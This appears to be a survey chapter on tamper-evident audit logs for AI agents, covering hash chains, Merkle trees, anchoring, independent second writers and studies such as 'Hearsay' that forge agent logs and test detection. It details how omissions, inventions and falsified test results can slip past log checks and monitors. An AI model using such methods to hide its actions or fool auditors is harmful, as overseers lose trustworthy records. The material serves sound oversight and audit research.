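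An anchor can be as simple as a hash printed in a newspaper. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has run a hash chain based on Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and that photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*. To change past entries undetected, Surety would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries and homes. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that hosts can also anchor one another, with each host periodically sending its latest chain digest to another, which writes it into its own log. Changing one log then means changing the others as well.

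A more formal option is a timestamping authority, a service that signs digests together with the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual protocol, RFC 3161. The host sends a digest, and the authority returns a signed token with the digest, a serial number and the time. If a sensor service claims that its private key had been stolen, reviewers can use the token as the proof of date they need.

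Tokens may also include the accuracy of their times. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, reviewers can order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. If each is accurate to one second, reviewers can't tell whether a token from 06:12:00 came before one from 06:12:01.5.

A timestamping authority prevents backdating but not equivocation. Under the protocol, it may not examine what it stamps, beyond checking the length of the digest, or name the requester in the token. At 06:13 the operator could get genuine tokens for two logs, one with 9.1 and one with 4.1, and decide later which to show. Preventing this requires either a record where outsiders can see every digest the operator has lodged or a rule, agreed beforehand, that only one series of tokens counts.

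### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a chain, Merkle trees and anchors in one logging system for AI agents and measured what each part contributes. The recorder sits between the agent and its tools. For each action it writes an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed;
- the verdicts of any automated policy checks;
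- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects, including what the tool returned;
- the documents and earlier outputs the agent relied on;
- the versions of the code involved;
- any other agent that delegated the task.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

It encodes each event in deterministic CBOR, hashes it and links it to the previous event. The full content goes into separate storage, which can be encrypted, and the chain contains only its digest and some basic details such as the tool's name. Each encrypted event has its own key, so an operator can open three events for an auditor and keep the other 997 closed. (A court that obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it.)

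After a set number of events, say 100, the recorder closes the batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch. It builds a Merkle tree over the events and links the tree's root Mₜ to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes Rₜ and a pointer to the previous batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and whose past entries are very hard to change. None of the log's content goes on the blockchain. If the operator later removes a whole batch, the next batch points to a root that nobody can find.

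Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system in five configurations, each adding features to the one before. They timed 10,000 simulated events per run over 30 runs. In a separate test, they tried four attacks at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. One was a fork, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, as they would if the operator showed different versions to different parties.

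| Configuration | Median total time per event | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring (full system) | 47.6 µs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

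There were no false alarms. The plain chain missed edits and deletions at one position out of ten, the last entry, because no later entry contained its digest. This gap matters because the last thing an agent did before an accident may be what reviewers most want to know. The Merkle tree detected changes to that entry too, because the system had already stored a digest of every event in the batch.

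The detection rates for the chain and the tree depend on the attacker being fairly weak. The chain caught an edit because the next entry still held the old digest, so the simulated attacker can't have recomputed the later entries. An attacker who did would have defeated both configurations, and only the anchor would have revealed the change. Forks are also undetectable without an anchor, because each branch is valid on its own. In the fork test, the researchers recorded a second branch and compared its roots with the anchored ones. Hash functions make a mismatch almost certain, so the 100% detection rate mainly confirms that the code works.

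The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, so it added about 27. The abstract wrongly gives the total, roughly 48, as the added time. Neither figure would be noticeable next to a tool call over a network. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the system built and signed a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event, which a working system could do in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. On five real recordings of the programming agent SWE-agent, with 38 events in all, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a plain-logging time of 2.4.

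Anchoring more often costs more but shortens the compromise window. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network and projected the price of anchoring 100,000 events. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a layer 2 network, which bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum more cheaply.

| Events per anchor | Compromise window at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
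|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The prices are only illustrative because they assume that one unit of Ethereum's currency costs $2,500 and that transaction fees stay fixed. At one event per second, 100,000 events take about 28 hours, and a 100-second window would cost about $2 a day. The windows also depend on how busy the agent is. If the shipment agent logged only four events an hour, a batch of 100 would take 25 hours to fill, and the operator would have all that time to edit it. It would therefore be sensible to close batches after a fixed time as well.

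The fixed fields made the records easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one relevant, while a search by field returned only the right event. A text search for delegated tasks had one relevant match in 13. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, and plain text is an easy baseline to beat. They acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the search method.

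Apart from those five recordings, the workloads were synthetic. The researchers didn't run the system with a timestamping authority or any other alternative to the blockchain, so the measurements don't show which anchor is better. Lost content can't be recovered from the anchored roots, only from a copy stored off the host. The system detects a missing batch, but not an event that the recorder never received or that someone left out of a batch before closing it.

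### Whom reviewers have to trust

Every anchor replaces trust in the operator with trust in something else. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds:

| Anchor | What reviewers have to trust | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest sent to another party | The holder of the signing key, and that the recipient kept its copy | Anyone with the public key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, and the auditors who watch it | Anyone with a proof from the log |
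| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and its signing key | Anyone with the authority's certificate |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and its history stays final | Anyone with the event and its proof |

A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree run by a third party, like the website certificate logs in Certificate Transparency.

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain for disputes between organisations because they consider it the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whose records to trust. Any outsider with the event and its proof can check it, and the anchor survives if the operator goes out of business. The argument is reasonable for firms whose agents deal with each other without a contract, since after an accident each firm may reject the other's choice of authority.

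The advantage is limited because reviewers still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Under the design, if two anchors from the same account conflict, the earlier one counts. But an operator with two accounts could anchor a different log from each and, after the accident, name the account that suits it. To prevent this, the operator has to identify its account in advance, for example in a signed public document. The parties also have to arrange storage for the events and proofs, which aren't on the blockchain. Companies that can settle all this beforehand can probably agree on a timestamping authority too.

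Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. They also accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor.

The shipment company is probably in that position, as it already has contracts with the trucking firm and an insurer. Its host could email the latest 32-byte root to both every minute, or about 46 kilobytes of digests a day for each recipient. The trucking firm might be a party to the dispute, but it can't use a digest to invent a matching log. At worst it could lose its copy or lie about it, and the insurer would still have its own. To rewrite the log unnoticed, the operator would need help from both recipients, who would rarely have the same interest in the outcome.

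With any of these anchors, the operator can also extend the compromise window by failing to send a digest on time and blaming a network fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that somebody has to watch for late anchors. In the shipment example, the insurer's computer could raise an alarm if no root had arrived for five minutes, so people could ask about the delay while the truck was still on the road.

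## Unchanged is not complete: why a second writer is needed

The insurer's alarm can detect a late root, but not a root computed from an incomplete log. Suppose that at 06:13 the agent released two containers, 117 and 118, and the harness logged only the release of 117. The host still sends its next root on time, and every inclusion proof verifies because nobody changed an entry.

Integrity means that the entries in a log have not changed since the host wrote them. Completeness means that the log has an entry for every event of a stated kind, such as release orders. Hash chains, Merkle trees and anchors protect integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder.

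Logs can also lose entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and adds every decision to a hash chain in a database. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they had reached the disk, then crashed it in each of five runs. It lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified, since a chain without its newest entries is simply a shorter chain. (An outside anchor would have revealed the loss only if the host had sent it after those entries.)

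In Shaw's normal design, the service doesn't answer until the decision is safely on disk, and an agent configured to "fail closed" doesn't act without an answer. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, the chain contained every decision that a client received. It also contained decisions on 287 requests that never got an answer, so an entry doesn't prove that the action took place. The design also can't stop an operator from sending a release order without consulting the service.

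### Two histories, one log

Zhao proves that no amount of cryptography on the host's own entries can show that they are complete. The argument starts from a claim that somebody wants to check. "Our agent is safe" is too vague. A claim is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who can supply them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim that every action met a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

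- contradicted, if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy;
- supported, if the evidence shows that the records cover every action and that each one complied;
- undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor then names the missing record.

Zhao's model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway under another team's control, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

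If two possible histories leave identical records, the rule has to give the same verdict for both, even if the claim is true in one and false in the other. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

In the shipment example, suppose the claim is that the agent released no container above 8 °C. In one possible history, it released only container 117, at 4.1 °C. In another, it also released container 118, at 9.1 °C, and the harness left that release out of the host log. The log is the same in both, so it can't support the claim.

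Zhao generalises this to any case in which somebody could add a forbidden action to the history without changing the independent records. No sound rule can then return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because they cover only the entries the audited party submitted. The root the insurer receives at 06:15 is a correct digest of a log that omits container 118, and the omission would stay hidden even if the host sent a root every second.

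Each proof takes only a few sentences, and the reasoning would apply to any kind of record. In practice, the proofs provide a question to ask anyone selling a complete log: if the agent had done one more forbidden thing, which record would look different? The standard is strict, because a sound rule is never wrong. Real reviewers accept some risk of error and often rely on samples, which Zhao leaves out of the model. An operator's log can still make a claim more likely without proving it.

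### Why refuting a claim is easier

One authenticated exception can refute a claim about every action. If reviewers have the sensor service's signed reading of 9.1 °C and the trucking firm's copy of the agent's release order, they know that a warm container left, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim that no warm container left, they need evidence about every release.

Refutation can also require a complete record when the violation is a failure to do something. If the policy requires a manager's approval and reviewers can't find one for container 117, they can conclude that it was never given only if they know the file of approvals has no gaps.

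Zhao's worked case uses both kinds of reasoning. Its records were constructed for teaching, without running an agent. A firm says that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the policy, a grant must cover each email. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a person must approve it before the email is sent. The agent and the authorization server that issues grants each write a separate log, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

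| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings record no emails |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded a person's earlier approval | This email complied, but the claim still needs every other delivery matched |
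| C | The agent's log has a click on "confirm", the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed, chained log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

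In states C and D, reviewers can't find a grant. They can call C a violation only because the server's log is complete for the period. In state E, the gateway reveals an email that the chain could not, but it doesn't show who sent it. The agent may have used another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program connected to it.

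### Three tests of independence

The mail gateway is a second writer, a party outside the host's control that keeps its own record of the same events. To decide whether a party qualifies, it helps to ask who can change it or switch it off, who holds its signing key, and whether a single fault could make its record and the host log wrong in the same way.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) fails the tests of control and keys, at least when the operator is under suspicion. In its design, the agent's runtime (roughly the harness) signs exactly one receipt for every tool call, so a checker can catch a model that invents a call or misreports a result. But completeness depends on the runtime, and an operator who controls the runtime can skip a receipt.

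In the design proposed in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's call holds the signing key. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. In most of the seven other receipt designs that Figuera surveys, the agent's platform or a gateway on the operator's side holds the key.

For the shipment agent, there are at least five possible second writers:

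| Second writer | Who controls it and its keys | Error it could share with the host log | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor service (the data source) | An outside firm | A reading from a broken thermometer | Whether the model received its answer |
| Network gateway | Whoever runs it, often the operator | A wrong answer from the service, which passes through both | Traffic that takes another route |
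| Process monitor on the host | Usually the operator | A crash or break-in that affects the whole machine | The content of a program's output, if it logs only whether the program succeeded |
| Model provider | The provider | A false temperature that the harness put in the model's input | What the harness did with the model's reply |
| Trucking firm (the counterparty) | The trucking firm | A mistaken order that both recorded faithfully | What the agent read before it gave the order |

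Whether a second writer is independent can depend on who is under suspicion. A process monitor may be independent of the agent but not of the operator. Dai and colleagues kept a second record of model traffic and processes that the harness could not write to, and in one set of runs they let each agent reach the network only through their logging proxy. They had to assume that the operator of this test environment was honest, because the operator could have rewritten both records.

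A model provider is outside the operator's control unless the same company runs the agent. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched their own record byte for byte. In the shipment example, the provider's copy would show the same altered 4.1 as the host log, so reviewers would also need the sensor service's copy.

The trucking firm knows nothing about the temperature request, but it knows how many containers it collected, so its record would expose the missing entry for container 118. It also has a reason to count carefully, since it would have to answer for any container it took without an order.

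A company might use a second AI model as a witness, for example to read photographs of a thermometer's dial. A model from another vendor can pass the tests of control and keys and still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated link.

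*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three vendors' models on 568 forecasting questions. That measure exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast on a question. Two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

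### PeerReview and Accountable Virtual Machines

Researchers in distributed systems, which are networks of cooperating computers, worked on this problem long before AI agents. In a network that spans several organisations, nobody can rely on each computer's account of itself. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, had the computers keep records of one another's messages. If the sensor service and the host both used PeerReview, the 06:12 reading would go through these steps:

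1. The service logs its answer and sends it with an authenticator, a signed statement of its log's latest chain digest.
2. The host logs the answer together with that authenticator and acknowledges it with an authenticator of its own.
3. Each side passes the authenticators it has received to the other side's witnesses, the computers assigned to check that party.
4. The host's witnesses regularly ask it for the log entries between its earliest and latest authenticators. They check that the entries form a single chain containing every digest the host has signed.
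5. The witnesses run a trusted copy of the host's software on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log.

The host can't later delete the answer without being detected, because the service and the witnesses hold the host's signature on a chain that includes the answer. It can't invent an answer either, because it would need a matching authenticator from the service. If the host keeps two versions of its log, no single chain will match all its authenticators. A hash chain that only the host holds has none of these properties.

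The host might also receive the answer and never acknowledge it. The witnesses can't tell this from a network fault, so they mark the host as suspected until it responds. An honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, extends that guarantee to cases where responsibility is a matter of degree.

PeerReview requires developers to adapt each program. In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues avoided this by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The program that runs the simulation logs every message and every unpredictable event, such as the exact timing of a hardware interrupt. Other parties keep the authenticators that come with the machine's messages. An auditor checks the log against those authenticators, then replays it on a clean copy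 of the software. If the owner has tampered with the logging program, either the log won't match the authenticators or the replay will diverge from the log, so the auditor doesn't have to trust that program.

The researchers examined 26 cheats for the online game Counterstrike and found that the method could detect them all, but detecting 22 of them depended on how the cheat worked. A cheater could rebuild an automatic aiming program to run outside the virtual machine and send it false mouse movements, which the log would record as the player's own. The other four, such as one for unlimited ammunition, would be detectable in any form because no game played honestly could produce the same messages.

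Replay can't check inputs that come from outside the network. PeerReview gives the example of a faulty weather station, which can report a light breeze as a gale and still have a consistent log. A thermometer wired directly to the host would have the same weakness, because only the host would receive its readings.

Replay is also harder with a language model, but reviewers could still replay the harness using the model's recorded replies, as long as the provider has copies. *AUDITA* also records the random seed and a digest of the model, an idea it traces to an earlier system that logged random choices.

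### When two records agree for the wrong reason

Suppose the sensor service and the trucking firm own separate thermometers and sign with separate keys, but a contractor calibrated both thermometers against a reference instrument that reads five degrees too low. The cargo is at about 9 °C, but the two firms report 4.1 °C and 4.3 °C. Because both thermometers have the same calibration error, the firms' agreement is not evidence that the cargo is cold.

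This kind of error destroyed a B-2 bomber, which crashed on take-off from Guam in February 2008. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, moisture had made three of its 24 air-pressure sensors disagree with the other 21, and the aircraft's computers recommended a recalibration. Nobody switched on the heaters to dry the sensors before recalibrating them. Stars and Stripes reports that the wet sensors distorted the calibration, so the computers treated the faulty data as correct. The recalibration removed the disagreement between the sensors, which had been a useful warning.

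Maintenance can cause a shared fault too. In another 2008 accident, two angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 stopped moving because water from the same rinsing three days earlier had frozen inside both, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Reviewers should therefore ask who calibrated and serviced each instrument. A different kind of evidence is even better, such as the cooling unit's power use or a chemical label on the medicine that changes colour when it gets warm.

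### Collusion and bypassed gateways

PeerReview can't expose a computer that misbehaves only towards a colluding computer that hides the evidence. The full guarantee requires that each computer or at least one of its witnesses be honest. Haeberlen and colleagues give a formula for how many witnesses to choose. If 20 of 100 computers are faulty, assigning eight random witnesses to each computer is enough to keep the chance that even one computer has only faulty witnesses below one in a thousand.

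Reviewers of a spoiled shipment have only a few possible witnesses, and these weren't chosen at random. The sensor service may want to hide a broken thermometer and the operator may want to hide a reckless release, so both would benefit from a record of 4.1 °C. Figuera suggests relying on several services, since a real action usually leaves receipts with more than one, but acknowledges that this isn't a cryptographic guarantee. It helps if the witnesses would lose money from opposite errors.

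A gateway's record is complete only for traffic that goes through the gateway. If the harness sends an order over a mobile connection instead, the gateway has nothing to record. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for checking evidence from agent evaluations, concedes that no receipt system can detect transactions withheld from the witness. Figuera's receipts have the same problem, because an empty log could mean that the agent was idle or that it acted through another channel.

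One solution is to make the other routes useless. If the trucking firm accepts only orders with the gateway's signature, an order that bypasses the gateway won't move a truck. Another is to record the effect of the order. A guard who counts trucks at the gate will count the one carrying container 118 no matter how the order arrived.

Even a complete record can look incomplete or mislead its owner if someone else searches it. Figuera points out that a public log could return ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would verify. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log and search it. Services can also submit each receipt to several independent logs so the owner can query them all.

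### If the writers aren't honest or accurate

Zhao's premise that the audited party never invents an action is reasonable for actions that would incriminate it. But hosts can write false entries. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the harness's hash chain verified in all 28. The premise also doesn't address a real release that the host logged with a false temperature, as in the shipment example.

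The proofs that a host's own log can't support a claim still hold without this premise, because more ways to lie only add histories that fit the same log. Refutations, however, become less secure. In state C of the email case, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, but only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If the operator can invent entries, a manager could send the email personally and then blame the agent, or release container 117 by hand and add an order from the agent to the log. To check, reviewers would need the provider's copy of what the model wrote.

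If the second writer is inaccurate, both verdicts can be wrong. Missing entries, such as those a gateway drops when it is busy, can make a false claim look supported or an innocent party look guilty. In state D, the auditors knew that the migration had destroyed an hour of the server's log, so they called the missing grant undecidable. If nobody had noticed the loss, they would have reported a violation. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the second writer's log is complete, such as consecutive entry numbers and a list of the writer's outages.

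## A test of second records on real agent runs

A second writer is useful only if it exposes false logs in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues measured whether it does. They had programming agents fix bugs, falsified some of the logs, and compared the logs with a record outside the harness's control. Neither Zhao's proof that a host's own entries can't show completeness nor the email case, which used invented records, measured this. The paper's title refers to the legal rule that a party can't establish a fact with its own out-of-court statement. It was published in September 2026 and revised in November to add a third set of runs.

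### What sixteen frameworks record

The study began with an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework's source code in three separate passes. It was not told what result the researchers expected, and it had to quote the file and line behind every score. None of the frameworks keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three partly meet this standard by keeping an append-only audit file. Fourteen either keep no durable log of the agent's sessions or rewrite or delete the log in normal operation.

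DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, scored the same code and also found no framework that met the standard. People re-judged 33 of the audit's other scores but none of these, so the finding depends on how well AI models read code. The finding also doesn't cover closed-source products such as Claude Code.

### The runs and the ledger

Dai and colleagues chose five of the sixteen harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. They ran each harness twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, with at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate faults from production software, such as a "dry run" option that writes data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, and another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was used for 84 runs on three of the harnesses and later for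 56 on the other two.

During each run, software outside the harness wrote a second record, the ledger. It has two sides:

- On the model side, a proxy (a relay for network traffic) logs every request that the harness sends to the model and every reply.
- On the environment side, a monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

Another program copies the harness's log as it grows, so if someone edits the log later, it won't match the copy. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public timestamping authority stamps its latest digest. In the shipment example, the model side would contain the temperature that the harness put in the model's input, and the environment side would show that the harness ran a program to fetch it.

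### What readers could tell from the log alone

The researchers first tested how much a careful reader could learn without the ledger. They gave three AI models the harness's log and two files of their own: the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code. Each model had to name the fault, quote its evidence, and label each quotation as either corroborated or supported only by the agent's own account.

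The researchers then labelled the quotations themselves, using fixed rules based on who wrote the passage. In one log, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message said that all checks had passed. Of the two, only a quotation from the tool's output counted as corroborated.

In separate sessions, the readers judged whether a log had been altered. The researchers made 115 false copies of logs from the Claude runs, of which 46 left something out, 28 rewrote an entry and 41 added one. Twenty people judged the same copies, with three verdicts on each. Five others read one log per task to name the fault.

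| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations that were corroborated | Altered copies it flagged | Clean copies it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

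The logs clearly helped the models diagnose faults. When given just the final code, the models named the fault in only 3 to 17% of runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence was corroborated. The study's own figures for corroboration are also too high, because they count tool output that the harness filed and could have falsified. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness hadn't written, and all of that material was in the researchers' two files.

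Gemini flagged more of the altered copies than any other model, but it also flagged 42% of the clean ones. If an auditor gave it 100 logs, ten of them altered, it would flag about nine of the altered logs and 38 of the clean ones. Claude would flag about five altered logs and five clean ones. Some of Gemini's false alarms came from the researchers' software, which had replaced repeated passages with placeholders. The SWE-agent logs were full of these placeholders, and Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 clean ones.

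Claude might detect cruder forgeries more often. The researchers had refined the alterations until Claude, shown both copies side by side, picked the false one 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Omissions are especially hard to detect. The researchers showed Claude the aider logs they had falsified during the run, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called all 14 logs with an invented sentence unfaithful, because the sentence reported a successful test run and the log had no test output. It also called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of the 13 honest logs, and that difference is too small to be much use. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest ones.

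Having the ledger didn't help the readers name the fault, but it did change the evidence they quoted. The share of quotations from material outside the harness's control rose from 22% to 34% for Claude and from 16% to 21% for the other two models. Much of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, recorded in the model traffic. That record proves the agent wrote the words, but not that they were true.

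### Checking the log against the ledger

Dai and colleagues therefore used a program to compare the two records. It treats each message from the model, each tool request and each tool output as a separate item, and makes two searches:

- The query looks for items in the ledger that are missing from the log, which are omissions.
- The reverse check looks for items in the log that are missing from the ledger, which are inventions or rewritten entries.

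Each log format needs its own short rule for dividing the log into items. Some formats may also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes to the log without sending to the model. These exemptions depend on the text's position in the log, never on its wording.

The harness's own hash chain had passed all 28 aider logs that were falsified during the run. In those logs, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented sentences. Together, the two searches flagged 98 of the 115 false copies from the Claude runs. The Claude test favoured the searches, because the researchers had used those logs to write the rules and could compare each false copy with its clean original.

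An auditor has one log and no clean original. The remaining tests copied that situation, with new false copies from the other two sets of runs:

| Runs | Inventions found | Rewrites found | Omissions found | Total | Clean logs the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
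| GPT-5.5, the other two | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms had the same harmless cause, and 27 of them came from SWE-agent. When an agent submits its work, the run ends before the output of the last command goes back to the model. That output is in the log but not in the model traffic, so the reverse check flags it as invented. The researchers had exempted final outputs for cline in advance, and extended the exemption to SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent after reading the DeepSeek logs. Aider caused four more alarms because its error message for a badly formed model edit looks like a model reply in the log.

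With every exemption in place, only one false alarm remained. But the researchers had written some of the exemptions to fit these logs, so this result is weak evidence about new logs. The reverse check flagged no clean logs in the GPT-5.5 runs, which are a fairer test because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. When they compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too lenient.

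The exemption for final outputs also caused the checks to miss their only rewrite on the 84 runs, which changed FAILED to PASSED in a final tool output. On the later cline runs, the reverse check detected a similar change in a test output that cline had shortened, but another exemption suppressed the alarm.

One figure in the table's last row depends on a later correction. The original scoring program detected only three of opencode's eight omissions because it misread the exported database. The researchers then decoded the export, counted all eight, and recorded their prediction as missed.

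### Tool calls missing from honest logs

On the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the query also flagged 15 logs in which nobody had planted an omission. All 15 came from SWE-agent and had real gaps. In a full count, 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had sent to SWE-agent (9%) were missing from the log.

In 21 of the missing calls, the model had requested several tools at once, which SWE-agent rejects. Another 14 used an option that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers couldn't explain the last two. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model but logged neither the requests nor the rejections. A reviewer would see the agent change course for no apparent reason. If the shipment agent had requested the release of containers 117 and 118 together and the harness had rejected the request, such a log would not show that the agent ever tried to release 118.

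Of 365 unaltered logs from the three sets of runs, 33 had a gap or an authorship error that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of those 33.

### When the harness deceives the model too

In the tests so far, the model traffic still contained the true text. A harness can prevent that by giving the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues tested this on 14 runs by modifying mini-SWE-agent to change a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The model side of the ledger then also contained the false result, so it agreed with the log.

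On the environment side, the monitor exposed the change by recording the test program's exit code separately from the harness. A program gives this code to the operating system when it ends, with zero meaning success and any other number meaning failure. The recorded code contradicted the log in all 11 runs that had a failing result to falsify, and the check raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

The agent fixed the bug in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. For the other two, Claude correctly concluded from the log alone that the bug was still there, but changed its answer to "fixed" when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but a ledger could plausibly mislead readers this way, since they may take its copy of a false result as independent confirmation.

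An exit code would not settle the shipment case, because a program that fetches a temperature normally exits with code zero whether the reading is 4.1 or 9.1. Reviewers would still need the sensor service's copy of the reading.

### The model provider's copies

The operator could have rewritten the ledger, so Dai and colleagues repeated both searches using the provider's matching copies of the 708 model calls instead of the ledger's records of them. They got the same findings on all 84 runs. An auditor could therefore check a log's model traffic without relying on the operator's ledger, provided the copies exist.

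The operator has a lot of control over whether the provider's copies can be retrieved. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, a customer can retrieve a call only if the original request had a storage setting turned on. For customers with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI always treats that setting as off. Dai and colleagues write that the operator can't change the provider's copies, but OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* documents a command that lets customers delete them.

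A missing copy isn't strong evidence of deletion, either. In the later cline and opencode runs, which streamed the model's replies, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. All 426 copies matched.

### Limits and size

The study used short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how well the rules work on logs from agents that run for hours or do other kinds of tasks. A script made most of the alterations, and a dishonest operator might choose different ones. Claude was also the agent in the first set of runs, which could have helped it when it read those logs. It named the fault in 83% of the DeepSeek runs and 88% of the GPT-5.5 runs, compared with 91% of its own.

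One operator carried out all the runs. In the first two sets, no technical control stopped a harness from bypassing the proxy or writing to the ledger. The researchers blocked both for the GPT-5.5 runs, and no outside connection succeeded.

The ledger can't show a change to the text of a final tool output, because that output never goes back to the model and the monitor records only the exit code. The reverse check also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing else records them.

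In two adversarial rounds of 50 attempts each, the original check caught 65 of 100 false entries. The researchers repaired the rules between the rounds, and the repaired check caught all 50 false entries in the second round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs, while the original had flagged none.

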